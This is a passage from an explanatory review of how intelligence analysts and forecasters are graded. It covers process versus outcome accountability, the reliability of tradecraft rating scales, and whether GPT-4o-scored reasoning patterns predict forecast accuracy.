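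| Hybrid | 622 | 0.297 | 9.9% | 81% |
| Outcome | 619 | 0.277 | 8.2% | 85% |

On the same questions, the process group's score was 19% worse than the outcome group's. The process group was also significantly less accurate than the hybrid group.

The gap between process and outcome grading grew by about 0.042 between the opening and closing of a typical question, but by only 0.012 between early and late questions in the season. The first increase suggests that the outcome group was better at revising its forecasts as events unfolded. The second is better evidence of a general skill that carried over to new questions, but it is much smaller. Both estimates are probably less certain than the published error margins imply, because the statistical model treated each day's score as a separate data point, and a group's forecast usually changes little from one day to the next.

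The gap between process and outcome grading was smaller for individual forecasters. The typical process-graded person scored 0.018 worse than the typical outcome-graded person, and the difference was not significant when the researchers measured distance from the truth rather than squared distance. The two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, and the outcome group did better on later ones. People under hybrid grading did as well as those under outcome grading throughout.

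The gap between the averages was three times as large as the gap between individuals, possibly because an average gains from disagreement. Suppose two people give an event 60% and 90%, and it happens. Their single-event scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, but their average forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. The improvement of 0.0225 equals the variance of the two forecasts. If outcome grading left people freer to disagree, more of their errors would have cancelled out. Chang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their individual and group analyses weight people and days differently, so it is only plausible.

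### What readers learned from the rationales

Forecasters graded on process were more helpful to other people. The researchers showed forecasters' rationales to the raters, who could change their own forecasts and credit the rationale that had persuaded them. One question was whether anyone would officially announce a no-fly zone over Syria before March 2015. A forecaster who put the chance at 15% explained that the zone would need hundreds of American aircraft and had no United Nations mandate. After reading this, a rater lowered their own forecast from 30% to 15%. No one announced a no-fly zone by the deadline.

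Readers updated their forecasts after 10.6% of views of rationales from the process group, 9.9% from the hybrid group and 8.2% from the outcome group. A process-graded rationale was about 29% more likely to change a reader's forecast than an outcome-graded one. About 85% of updates improved the reader's accuracy, and the average improvement was similar across the three groups of writers. Per thousand views, process-graded writers produced roughly 90 helpful updates and 16 harmful ones, compared with 70 and 12 for outcome-graded writers.

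The process group's rationales were more persuasive, but the advice in them was no better. Raters found them more useful, but almost all of that advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for their greater length and heavier use of the guidelines. The credit for each update is also uncertain, because it depends on readers knowing what changed their minds. Someone who returned to the Syria question in November might have lowered the forecast anyway.

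Even so, the benefit matters for intelligence agencies, which write reports for other people to use. A bare "Kessel, 75%" would give a minister little reason to act. The results also fit Holmström and Milgrom's model, in which people put their effort into whatever part of the job earns the reward. Half the process score depended on writing comments that others found useful, and the process group wrote more useful comments. The hybrid group came close to the best result on both measures, which is some evidence against the fear that people with two goals will neglect one of them.

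### Why rewarding good practice did not produce the best forecasts

Forecasters could mark which of the ten guidelines they had used in each comment, and on average they marked 1.6. In all three groups, people who marked more guidelines were more accurate. People whose comments earned higher ratings also tended to forecast better, with a correlation of 0.27. The process score therefore seemed to measure the right things, yet the group graded on process was the least accurate of the three.

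The guidelines made little difference to accuracy, which is part of the answer. Each extra guideline used per comment was associated with an improvement of 0.04 standard deviations in accuracy. Process-graded forecasters were about 0.10 standard deviations less accurate than outcome-graded forecasters who reported using the same number of guidelines. Even if the extra guidelines had caused that improvement, the average process-graded forecaster would have needed to use two or three more per comment to catch up.

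The guidelines may not have caused the improvement. People who use many guidelines may also be more curious, better informed or willing to spend more time on a question, and rewarding people for using guidelines doesn't give them those qualities. The same problem applies to the four behaviors in the first half of the process score. For example, frequent updating had predicted accuracy in years when nobody graded forecasters on it, perhaps because those who updated often were following the news.

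Another comparison in the experiment adds to this doubt. Chang and colleagues also had a group of outcome-graded forecasters who had not taken the CHAMPS KNOW course. Their averaged forecasts scored 0.269, against 0.277 for those who had, and the difference was not significant. Averaging may hide some of the benefit of training, since it cancels errors that training might have prevented. But if the course made no visible difference to a group's forecasts that year, a reward for following it probably wouldn't have made much difference either.

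People in the process group may also have claimed to use guidelines just to look good. If so, their claims should have predicted accuracy less well than the claims of people in the other groups. The researchers found no sign of this, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule it out.

Chang and colleagues favor the explanation that forecasters learned things from the results that the guidelines didn't cover. An outcome-graded forecaster could try a method, see the score and drop the method if it failed. Process-graded forecasters learned how questions had turned out, but they didn't get a breakdown of their Brier scores until the season ended. They also had less reason to care about those scores, and polishing rationales left them less time to check whether a forecast of 75% was still right. The experiment can't separate the effect of better feedback from the effect of a different goal.

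This affects the test Tetlock and Mellers proposed for the intelligence agencies, which was to check whether analysts with high process ratings are also more accurate. A positive correlation would be good evidence that the ratings identify better forecasters, but much weaker evidence that grading people on process makes them forecast better. In the tournament, good practice was correlated with accuracy within each group, but outcome grading still produced the more accurate forecasts.

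### Weak points in the design

The tournament's largest reported effect comes from its weakest comparison, between graded and ungraded forecasters. The ungraded group had a Brier score of 0.411, far worse than any graded group. But the researchers did not randomly assign people between this group and the three main ones. They recruited its members separately through media coverage, with fewer entry requirements, and put them on a different platform without training or feedback. Chang and colleagues infer that outcome grading improved accuracy about twice as much as process grading. The ratio is nearer 1.7 on the raw scores, and both figures depend on this poorly matched baseline. Without a randomized group that had the training but no grade, nobody can tell whether process grading helped these forecasters, hurt them or did nothing.

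The comparison between process and outcome grading is much stronger, but the two groups differed in more than their goals. The outcome group received accuracy scores whenever a question resolved, about three times a month. The process group received scores monthly, and for the first three months it got examples of good rationales in place of ratings of its own. Slow feedback may therefore explain some of the process group's disadvantage. It explains less convincingly why the gap grew, since the process group's feedback became more complete as the season went on.

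The process group also had a higher dropout rate, about 20% compared with 15% in the outcome group. If the people who left were better forecasters, or if their old forecasts remained in the averages, the process group would have looked worse for reasons unrelated to how its members reasoned. Dropout can't fully explain the process group's worse results, because nearly as many people left the hybrid group, which still forecast better than the process group.

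The researchers published what they describe as an exact copy of the monthly letter to process-graded forecasters. In it, they first tell the forecasters that they will be judged on the accuracy of their forecasts, then explain how their process will be scored. The statement about accuracy may be an error in the published copy. If the forecasters received the letter in that form, some may have misunderstood how they were graded, which would probably have made the process and outcome groups more alike and hidden part of the true difference.

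Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one version of process grading. Critics could object that its guidelines were too vague or wrong for the task, or that forecasters needed comments on how they had applied each one. A board that read whole reports and explained its marks might teach analysts more than a monthly score does. Process grading elsewhere might also work less well than the version tested, since few organizations can build a process score from three years of data on what predicts accuracy.

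The tournament also had many questions that resolved quickly. Such questions suit outcome grading, but agencies often lack them. The forecasters were volunteers, of whom 94% had a university degree and 39% had taken part the year before.

### Good rules, bad rules and luck

The laboratory studies and the tournament may disagree because they gave people rules of different quality. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) had people learn to predict uncertain results from several clues. People graded on process made more errors of conformity, sticking too closely to a rule, while those graded on outcomes made more errors of deviation, straying too far from it.

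A simple calculation shows how either mistake can lower accuracy. Suppose a rule for predicting border closures is right 70% of the time and nothing can predict the exceptions. An analyst who always follows it is right 70% of the time. A colleague who is annoyed by the misses and goes against the rule at random in 30% of cases is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Now suppose a new government takes over and the rule becomes right only 40% of the time. The analyst who keeps following it is right 40% of the time, while someone who notices the change and predicts the opposite is right 60% of the time.

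Outcome grading encourages people to depart from the rule they are given, which hurts them when the rule is good and helps them when it is bad. An older experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, described in a 2014 review by Patil and colleagues, fits this account. People who were given a useful rule were less likely to use it if they had to answer for their accuracy, because they were looking for something better. Sluga similarly concludes from the 2017 experiments that process grading usually does better in the laboratory, but that outcome grading does better when the process standard is wrong for the task.

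Managers may be able to reduce both errors without changing how they grade. In two further studies, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers varied the norms of people's groups. Norms focused on the self weakened the link between process grading and excessive conformity, while norms focused on other people weakened the link between outcome grading and excessive deviation. An agency that grades process might therefore want a culture in which analysts feel free to depart from the usual method, though nobody has shown that this works over a career.

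Chang's dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), covers a series of studies on highly random and politically charged tasks. Accountability generally did not improve people's performance and sometimes made it worse, although certain kinds helped in some settings. The tournament therefore does not prove that accountability helps with unpredictable events in general.

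Few outside researchers have checked these findings. Tetlock is an author of both the tournament study and the 2017 experiments on rules, and he supervised the dissertation. Sluga describes independent replications of research on process and outcome accountability as "virtually nonexistent" and attempted one. It repeated the simpler kind of task that de Langhe and colleagues used and added a version in which some clues were useless. Process grading again seemed to improve judgment, but the effect was about half the original size and the statistical evidence was equivocal. People under process grading showed some signs of understanding the task better. Their confidence was about as well calibrated as that of people under outcome grading, so the calibration advantage that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates reported in 1996 did not reappear.

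## Whether graders agree on tradecraft scores

In the forecasting tournament, an average of nearly eleven people rated each comment, so one eccentric rater made little difference. ODNI has only two graders and a reviewer for each report, so it depends more on inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different graders give the same work the same score. According to van Gelder, nobody had published research on the reliability of ODNI's scale before 2017, when his group, the SWARM project at the University of Melbourne, began to study it.

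### How researchers measure agreement

The usual measure of agreement between graders is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It compares how much graders' scores differ on the same report with how much scores differ from report to report. Suppose two graders each score the same three reports out of 24.

| Report | Graders who mostly agree | Graders who often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Kessel crossing | 16 and 14 | 18 and 12 |
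| Port strike | 10 and 12 | 8 and 14 |
| Grain prices | 20 and 18 | 22 and 16 |

The reports' average marks are 15, 11 and 19 in both columns. Let B be the variance of those averages multiplied by the number of graders, here 16 × 2 = 32. Let W be the typical variance between marks for the same report, which is 2 when the graders are two points apart and 18 when they are six points apart. With two graders, the ICC of a single mark is

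(B − W)/(B + W)

or 0.88 for the graders who mostly agree and 0.28 for the others. The ICC of the two graders' average is (B − W)/B, which gives 0.94 and 0.44. Averages are more reliable because some of the graders' errors cancel out. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 is fair, 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and anything higher is excellent.

An ordinary correlation would miss some disagreements. If one grader always gave five points less than the other, their marks would correlate perfectly, but the ICC would fall. The ICC also falls when the reports' average scores are close together. If the three averages had been 14, 15 and 16, the same two-point gaps between graders would have produced an ICC of zero.

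### Two experiments with students

Marcoci and colleagues recruited 41 postgraduate students in London who knew how universities use marking guides but had no training in intelligence. After spending about half an hour reading a simplified version of ODNI's guide, the students marked 27 reports on fictional problems, with three students marking each report. The problems contained all the information needed to solve them. The researchers left out the consistency standard because there were no earlier judgments to compare with.

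For a second experiment, the researchers recruited 36 new students and added 45 minutes of calibration, in which groups of two or three agreed on marks for a practice report. Each student then worked alone to mark one of 13 reports. In both experiments, they compared the students' marks with quality ratings from members of the SWARM team, whom they treated as experts. The experts agreed well with one another, with an ICC of 0.794 for three raters.

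| Students | How the marks were combined | ICC for three graders | 95% confidence interval | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Added up | 0.294 | −0.330 to 0.654 | 0.293 |
| Untrained | Weighted | About 0 | −1.607 to 0.322 | 0.262 |
| Trained | Added up | 0.612 | −0.101 to 0.894 | 0.614 |
| Trained | Weighted | 0.491 | −0.444 to 0.861 | 0.512 |

The untrained students' results count against the criticism that the standards are mere common sense, because people relying on common sense should have agreed more. Training seems to have improved agreement a lot, but the intervals are wide, overlap heavily, and all include zero. The trained students' ICC comes from only ten reports, because some students didn't turn up and three reports had just two graders.

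The choice of reports also made the training look more effective than it was. Marcoci and colleagues reused the 13 reports on which the untrained students had agreed least. Some of that disagreement was presumably due to chance in who marked which report, so new students would probably have agreed better even without training (regression to the mean). The untrained students' ICC on those 13 reports was about zero, so comparing it with the later 0.612 overstates the improvement.

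The gaps between students' marks are less open to this objection. Two untrained students marking the same report differed by an average of 5.4 points out of 24 across all the reports, and by 5.6 on the 13 reports. Trained students differed by 4.1. Regression to the mean can't explain much of that fall, since the 13 reports had been only slightly more contentious than the full set. But 4.1 points is still a lot. If one grader gave the Kessel report 16, a colleague could easily have given it 12.

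The training groups may have inflated the ICC too. Students who had trained together then marked the same report, and each group marked a different one. If discussion had made one group lenient and another harsh, this would have counted as a difference between the reports and raised the ICC. Still, arbitrary leniency would not have brought the students' marks closer to the experts' ratings, so some of the improvement is probably real. The experts, however, knew the problems and their solutions, so they may have given some credit for right answers as well as for good reasoning.

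All the ICCs in the table describe the average of three students' marks. If r is the reliability of one grader, the reliability of k graders' average is

kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Working backwards, 0.612 for three trained students implies only about 0.34 for one. Marcoci and colleagues conclude that nobody should grade a report alone.

### What the students still disagreed about

Training mainly improved agreement on uncertainty, alternatives, relevance and visuals. Trained students still disagreed substantially about sources, logic and accuracy, which are more important than visuals. More training might improve agreement on these, or the standards may need clearer wording.

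As in ODNI's own guide, the accuracy marks depended on how a judgment was worded, not on whether it came true. In the researchers' totals, an unclear judgment earned 0 points, a conditional one 2 and an unconditional one 3. An unconditional forecast that Arvenia will close the crossing would therefore have scored higher than a conditional one, even if the crossing stayed open.

The method of combining the marks also affected the results. The weighted method sorted reports into five categories, each with minimum marks on every standard, and was generally stricter about evidence and reasoning. The Kessel report would have earned 14 of 21 points on the seven standards other than accuracy and consistency. But the weighted method would have put it in the bottom category, because the next category required at least a "good" on alternatives and a "fair" on visuals.

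Under such rules, one disputed mark can move a report into another category, which may be why the weighted ICCs for three graders were lower. But for pairs of trained students across all 13 reports, the weighted ICC was slightly higher, at 0.514 compared with 0.473. The experiments were too small to show which method is more reliable, but they do show that an agency quoting a reliability figure for the standards must also say how it combines the marks.

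### Fifteen graders and sixty-four reports

The SWARM project's companion study was much larger. Its fifteen graders had experience marking essays and had completed or were studying for research degrees. After a two-hour calibration session, they each marked the same 64 reports over four days, which avoided the problem of separate groups marking separate reports. The reports again concerned fictional, self-contained problems.

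| Graders averaged | ICC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | 0.268 to 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.196 to 0.799 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.416 to 0.800 |
| 15 | 0.897 | 0.846 to 0.936 |

The figures for one and three graders are close to those for the trained students in London, which makes both studies more believable. One trained grader is unreliable, three are just about reliable enough, and fifteen are very reliable but expensive.

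Dropping the visuals standard improved agreement almost as much as doubling the number of graders. With three graders, dropping it raised the ICC from 0.608 to 0.759, while keeping it and using six graders gave 0.768. These reports were answers to reasoning puzzles, which rarely need a map, so the visuals standard may not lower agreement as much in an agency's own reports.

Disagreement among graders lowers the observed correlation between tradecraft scores and accuracy. In the earlier example, with a true correlation of 0.5 and 340 forecasts, the observed correlation would be about 0.27 with one grader, 0.32 with two and 0.42 with fifteen. A researcher who uses one grader per report could easily conclude that tradecraft matters less than it does.

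Neither study used ODNI's own graders, who have far more experience but also mark harder reports. ODNI's graders discuss their marks until they agree, while the researchers averaged independent marks. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it can also let the more confident grader decide the mark. Van Gelder sees grounds for "cautious optimism" about ODNI's use of three people but says outsiders don't know how reliable its marks are.

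A small team can reach higher agreement. In *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (2025), Manger and van der Weide describe how two people applied the scale to 105 reports from a Dutch military training course. The graders marked five reports, discussed their differences and revised their instructions, then did the same with another ten. On ten more, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then split the remaining reports between them, so most reports had only one grader. These two people learned to mark alike, but a third person with the same instructions might not match them.

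### Whether the scale measures rigour

Graders can agree and still be measuring the wrong thing. Van Gelder finds the scale plausible on its face but notes that no independent gold standard exists to check it against. He also thinks some standards have the wrong boundaries. The sourcing standard covers both sources and methods, so a grader has to give a single mark to a report that describes its informants carefully but omits its methods. Alternatives and logic are separate standards, but they overlap because much intelligence work consists of finding the best explanation, which can't be done well without considering alternatives. An analyst who quickly dismisses road repairs at Kessel could therefore lose marks under both standards.

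He also doubts that one guide can suit every grader. At 26 pages, it is too short to teach a novice how to judge an argument, a subject that fills whole textbooks. An expert may spot a report's fatal flaw within minutes but still have to work through the rest of the guide, and tired graders may just tick boxes.

Agencies don't fully agree on what belongs in such a guide. *Expert Panel Portal*, from the Hunt Lab in Melbourne, which van Gelder directed, describes two other marking guides based on ICD 203. The US Air Force added timeliness and engagement with customers, while Canada's military intelligence command added the use of structured techniques. The same report could therefore earn different grades in the two countries even if no grader made a mistake.

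Intelligence professionals are more positive about the standards. *Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence* (Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin, 2022) reports a survey of 108 of them, conducted as part of research for NATO. Respondents strongly endorsed every part of ICD 203, although they supported its aims more strongly than its means. They also believed their organizations complied well. This is good evidence that the profession accepts the standards but weak evidence of compliance, since the survey measured people's impressions of their own employers. If graders can't agree on whether a report meets a standard, the analysts who wrote it can sincerely believe that it does.

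Actual marks have been low, averaging around 40% of the maximum in two studies. Manger and van der Weide's reports averaged 8.2 of 21 points. They cite a 2022 study by Thorburn and colleagues, *The IC Rating Scale as a Measure of Analytic Rigor*, in which fictional reports by professional analysts and members of the public averaged 10.2 of 24. The reports may have been mediocre, or the scale may include criteria that a sound report doesn't need to meet. Manger and van der Weide suspect that some Dutch reports got low sourcing marks because the writers were hiding details to protect their methods. If so, graders were penalizing secrecy rather than carelessness. They also question whether a scale written for American agencies suits anyone else's reports.

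More than a decade of use in the United States is a poor argument that the standards are valid and reliable, because an agency can use a faulty scale for decades if nobody checks it. Marcoci and colleagues have a better defence. Brief training brought students' marks closer to expert judgment, and ODNI's graders have more training and work in teams, though training and teamwork can't correct a guide that rewards the wrong things. They also accuse critics of expecting too much from a reform that could only bring modest improvements. Their correlation of 0.614 is probably the best evidence that the scale measures something about good reasoning.

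A different approach is to start a report with full marks and deduct them for specific flaws. Van Gelder describes this "stress test" for reasoning in *What might an alternative to the ODNI Rating Scale look like?* (2019) and credits the idea to his colleague Ashley Barnett. The Kessel report would lose marks for dismissing the road repairs too quickly but not for lacking a map.

*Help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence* describes the trade-off and asks for volunteers to test the method against ODNI's scale. The method's developers call a report well reasoned if its arguments establish its conclusion, a much narrower requirement than ODNI's standards. Graders should find this test quicker and easier to apply, but it gives no credit for a report's other virtues. The appeal includes no results, and the scale's best-known critics are developing the rival method, so an independent comparison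 would be especially useful.

### Language models as graders

A language model could mark thousands of reports, which would remove the main obstacle to using more graders. But no published test seems to compare a model's marks on ODNI's scale with those of a trained human panel. *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, from the US Air Force unit 55WG/A2, still treats it as an open question how to verify that AI-written intelligence summaries meet ICD 203.

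The software project *0011, LLM-rubric scoring of analytic standards (ICD-203)* uses a model to score notes on four of the standards and can enforce a minimum score. The developers are waiting for a suitable set of examples before they check the scores against human marks, so they advise users in the documentation to treat the scores as relative.

The closest research is in computer security, where *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) describes a system for grading reports from security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's networks for attacks. The system gives a language model a checklist based on what practitioners look for, with guidance on breaking each item into smaller parts, and combines this detailed assessment with a broader one. The researchers took this approach because general-purpose models can miss what matters in a specialist field, even when given detailed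 instructions. Intelligence reports would probably pose the same problem.

Testing a model grader requires a reliable human standard. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, call expert human graders the gold standard for open-ended tasks, though slow and expensive. For tradecraft, a single human grader is a poor standard. If the 15-rater study is a fair guide, a model that gave every report its true mark would correlate at only about 0.60 with a single grader, because the highest possible correlation is the square root of that grader's reliability. The maximum rises to 0.78 against the average of three graders and 0.95 against the average of fifteen. A developer who tested a model against one grader per report could therefore reject an excellent model.

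Running the same model fifteen times would not replace fifteen people. The scores might agree almost perfectly, but they would share whatever systematic errors the model makes, and averaging would not remove them.

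## Whether better-reasoned forecasts are more accurate

Consistent marks help an agency only if they measure something that matters, such as accuracy. Forecasting tournaments are a good place to check this, because many of their scored forecasts come with written rationales. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning with accuracy in 55,463 forecasts from the IARPA tournament, which ran for four seasons from 2011 to 2015. Chang and colleagues ran their experiment on process and outcome grading in the last season.

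### Scoring sixty patterns of reasoning

The researchers kept only the first rationale each person wrote on each yes-or-no question. They dropped rationales of under ten words, many of which were stock phrases such as "Affirming prior forecast". The rest had a median length of 35 words, so they are notes rather than full reports. An invented example, accompanying a 40% forecast on the Kessel crossing, might read: "Arvenia closed a crossing in two of its last six trade disputes. Customs staff have orders to prepare, so I'd go a little higher, but only five weeks are left."

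The researchers then defined sixty patterns of reasoning, which they call Explanation Quality Markers. For almost every pattern, they predicted whether forecasts that showed it would be more or less accurate. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, gave each rationale 0 points for a pattern that was absent, 1 for partial evidence and 2 for clear evidence. The Kessel note would get points for using past cases, for adjusting a starting figure upwards and for considering the time left.

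Ten patterns were too rare to use. The researchers combined the other fifty into one score using LASSO, a form of regression that weights each pattern by how much it helps to predict accuracy and sets the weights of unhelpful patterns to zero. They fitted the weights on four-fifths of the data and tested the score on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every fifth.

For single forecasts, accuracy was the improvement in Brier score over the median of the eleven forecasts that other people had made just before. The composite score correlated with this measure at 0.19. For forecasters, accuracy was each person's average over a season, relative to other people on the same questions, and the correlation was 0.51. Older text-analysis methods, which mostly count words from fixed lists, reached only 0.06 for single forecasts and 0.39 for forecasters.

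### Why one outcome says so little

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. The composite score therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in the accuracy of single forecasts and 26% of the variation between forecasters. Even a perfect measure of reasoning could not have come close to 100% for single forecasts, because the outcome of a single event is mostly luck.

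Suppose the true chance that a crossing closes is 70% and the crowd says 60%. Half the forecasters say 70% and half say 50%.

| | Chance | Gain over the crowd from saying 70% | Gain over the crowd from saying 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing closes | 0.7 | +0.07 | −0.09 |
| Crossing stays open | 0.3 | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Expected gain | | +0.01 | −0.03 |

If a grader could tell from the rationale alone which forecasters had the right probability, the grader's marks would correlate with the gains at only 0.21 over many such events, explaining about 4.5% of the variance. If each forecaster answered thirty independent questions like this one, the marks would correlate with their average gains at 0.77. The real ceiling in the tournament is unknown, but 0.19 may not be far below it.

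The higher figure probably has another cause besides averaging. The season score covers a forecaster's probabilities on every day that a question was open, so it rewards updating, while the measure for single forecasts does not. The figure may be as high as 0.51 partly because people who write careful rationales also revise their forecasts.

Karvetski and colleagues also compared the composite score with other signs of skill, using 990 cases in which someone forecast in two consecutive seasons. For single forecasts, the composite's average correlation with accuracy was 0.16, slightly better than the 0.13 for the person's accuracy in the previous season. For a forecaster's overall accuracy, past accuracy was clearly the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.70. The composite's correlation was 0.55, about as strong as that for the average size of a person's updates, where smaller updates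 went with better accuracy.

A track record is therefore a better guide to accuracy than good prose, but it takes a long time to build, whereas a manager can score a new analyst's first report the day it arrives. Because the researchers tested these signs one at a time, it is unclear how much a process score adds when the analyst's track record is already known. Under Holmström's informativeness principle, that is the more important question for hybrid grading.

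### Weak forecasts are easier to spot than excellent ones

When the researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score, most of the difference in accuracy was among the lowest-scoring groups. Forecasts in the lowest group did worse than the crowd by 0.13 on average, and those in the third-lowest group by 0.04. Accuracy rose by 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. The pattern for forecasters was similar but less extreme, and their accuracy still rose noticeably near the top.

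A plausible explanation is that a writer whose rationale rests on a hunch has done little work, while one who writes a thorough rationale may still have missed the decisive fact. An agency could use such a score to send weak drafts back for more work, but it would be a poor way to choose between two good drafts.

Using the composite to pick individual forecasts also did little to improve a crowd's forecast. The researchers took the first thirty forecasts on a question and kept the ten or twenty with the best rationales. This barely changed the accuracy of the median, which already gives little influence to outliers. Picking the forecasters whose rationales were best on average worked better.

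### A second set of forecasts

GPT-4o might have recognized events from 2011 to 2015 and scored rationales higher when their forecasts had come true. To address this, Karvetski and colleagues applied the score, with its weights unchanged, to a newer experiment on teamwork. Its questions resolved in the summer of 2025, well after the model's training data ended in October 2023. Forecasters in this experiment also estimated quantities instead of probabilities of events.

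The correlations were 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, only a little lower than before. This is good evidence that the score doesn't depend on the model's memory or on the quirks of one tournament. But the correlations are less precise than a sample of 42,809 rationales suggests, because the rationales covered only 24 questions, and a surprising outcome on one question affects the accuracy of everyone who answered it.

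### What good rationales have in common

Of the 36 patterns with a clear link to forecasters' accuracy, 34 went in the predicted direction. More accurate forecasters cited facts and considered the time left, while less accurate ones oversimplified, relied on gut feeling and looked only for evidence that supported their view. The composite gave its largest positive weight to rationales whose tone matched the stated probability. An argument that an event was nearly certain, for example, would not match a forecast of 55%.

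The weights of individual patterns are less trustworthy than the composite. "Extreme confidence" had the largest negative weight for single forecasts, while the very similar pattern "inevitable or impossible" had the second-largest positive weight. When two patterns overlap this much, regression can give them opposite weights that mean little on their own.

Earlier researchers had found some of the same habits with simpler tools. For *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (published in a journal under another title in 2022), Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues trained a program to detect comparison classes, such as Arvenia's last six trade disputes. They also measured dialectical complexity, or how much a writer weighs conflicting arguments. Across four years of the IARPA tournament, forecasters' accuracy correlated at 0.32 with using comparison classes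 and 0.28 with dialectical complexity. In a later tournament with 485 paid forecasters, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.20.

That team also found that forecasters' own claims in the last season to have used a comparison class correlated only 0.15 with accuracy, while the program's measure of such use in the same people's rationales correlated 0.33. Agencies that ask analysts to certify their own methods should probably read the reports as well.

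Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, studied 2,284 people on the public site Good Judgment Open. Their programs could distinguish the best forecasters from the worst by language alone about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best 500 forecasters wrote longer rationales, used less emotional language, referred more to the past and expressed uncertainty more often than the worst 500.

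But when Zong and colleagues compared financial analysts' more and less accurate forecasts of company earnings, the more accurate ones contained fewer uncertain statements. Both results could be true if good forecasters admit doubt more often than bad ones, but any given forecaster is less likely to be right when doubtful than when confident. Zong and colleagues found some support for this in the earnings data, where analysts who hedged more had smaller errors on average, but the correlation was −0.24 among 19 analysts and could easily be chance. Because the evidence on hedging is mixed, it is safer for a grader to reward a match between tone and probability than to reward hedging itself.

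A forecast's probability may sometimes be a better guide to its accuracy than its written rationale. Shinitzky, Shemesh and colleagues (2024), in *Improving geopolitical forecasts with 100 brains and one computer*, trained a model to predict which of 1,530 forecasts would be correct, using the rationales, personality measures and peer ratings. They reported excellent accuracy on forecasts held back from training. According to Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, the most useful features were how extreme a probability was and how far it lay from the group's average, followed by language. Martin also points out that the data covered only 153 people and ten questions, which makes it hard to know how the model would do elsewhere.

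GPT-4o's prompt for the Explanation Quality Markers included the forecast's probability. The researchers tried six variations of the prompt, all of which kept the probability, and their comparisons did not include a forecast's distance from the crowd. Some of the composite's success may therefore come from the forecast itself rather than the reasoning.

### How the patterns compare with the tradecraft standards

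The sixty patterns overlap only partly with the nine standards that ODNI uses.

| Tradecraft standard | Nearest patterns | Result in the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Judging a source's credibility | Too rare to test |
| Uncertainty | Tone that matches the probability; confidence in each step of the argument | Largest positive weight for tone; confidence in each step too rare to test |
| Distinguishing | None | |
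| Alternatives | Confirmation bias; scenarios; conflicting arguments | Negative weight for confirmation bias; no weight for the others |
| Relevance | None | |
| Logic | Oversimplification; causal reasoning | Negative weights for both |
| Consistency | Updating an earlier forecast | Almost no weight, but the data contained only first rationales |
| Accuracy | Speculative words such as "might" | Negative weight |
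| Visual | None | |

A pattern with no weight in the score may still correlate with accuracy, but it added nothing once the other patterns were included. Even so, the tournament provides decent support for parts of three or four standards and almost no evidence on the rest. The most serious gap is sourcing, because volunteers who worked from news stories and wrote only a few dozen words seldom assessed their sources, whereas an analyst with a second-hand informant has to.

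The standards also leave out habits associated with accuracy. None of the nine covers how often similar events have happened, so the Kessel report could get full marks without mentioning Arvenia's earlier trade disputes. Forecasters who considered only the case in front of them were less accurate, and that pattern had one of the largest negative weights for forecasters.

### Human readers and long rationales

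The raters in Chang and colleagues' experiment had already judged the usefulness of many of the last season's rationales, so Karvetski and colleagues could compare human ratings with the composite score on the same 5,190 rationales. They fitted the score's weights only to the earlier seasons. The newer teamwork experiment also had human ratings, but of helpfulness.

| Correlation with accuracy | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
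|---|---|---|
| IARPA tournament: composite score | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| IARPA tournament: human ratings | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Teamwork experiment: composite score | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Teamwork experiment: human ratings | 0.19 | 0.33 |

In the tournament, the ratings were almost useless for predicting whether a single forecast would be accurate. The accuracy gap between forecasters is less certain because it is based on 141 people and could be due to chance (p = 0.097). It was wider and statistically significant when the researchers included people with fewer rated rationales.

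Disagreement between raters can't explain why the correlation between ratings and accuracy was only 0.07. Two raters' marks for the same rationale had a correlation of about 0.33, close to the reliability of a single trained grader in the SWARM project's study. But each rationale had about eleven ratings, and by the formula for averaging graders, their mean would have a reliability of about 0.85. Perfectly reliable ratings would have raised the correlation with accuracy only to about 0.08, so the raters agreed reasonably well as a group, but on something other than accuracy.

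Much of the agreement among raters reflected the length of the rationales. Ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of a rationale's word count, although length had almost no relationship with the accuracy of single forecasts. Raters also gave facts more credit than they deserved as a guide to accuracy, and hardly marked anyone down for extreme confidence. Process grading may encourage padding. In the 2022 study, Karvetski and colleagues found that forecasters graded on process wrote about 21 more words per rationale but were only 0.04 standard deviations more accurate, after allowing for training and teamwork.

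The comparison was somewhat unfair to the raters. They could not see the writer's probability, so they could not notice when a confident argument came with a forecast of 55%, the mismatch that the most heavily weighted pattern measures. They were also judging whether a rationale was useful, and a long list of facts can be useful even if its author's forecast is wrong.

The teamwork experiment is a further reason not to conclude that language models are simply better judges. Its raters favored length almost as much, with a correlation of 0.53, but their ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the composite did. The composite outperformed raters in both datasets only at predicting the accuracy of forecasters.

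### A process score built from outcomes

The composite is a process score in the sense that it can be calculated from a rationale before the outcome is known. But the researchers chose its weights based on which forecasts had proved accurate. ODNI did not develop its standards this way, so the correlation of 0.51 cannot be attributed to them or to any other checklist that an agency writes in advance.

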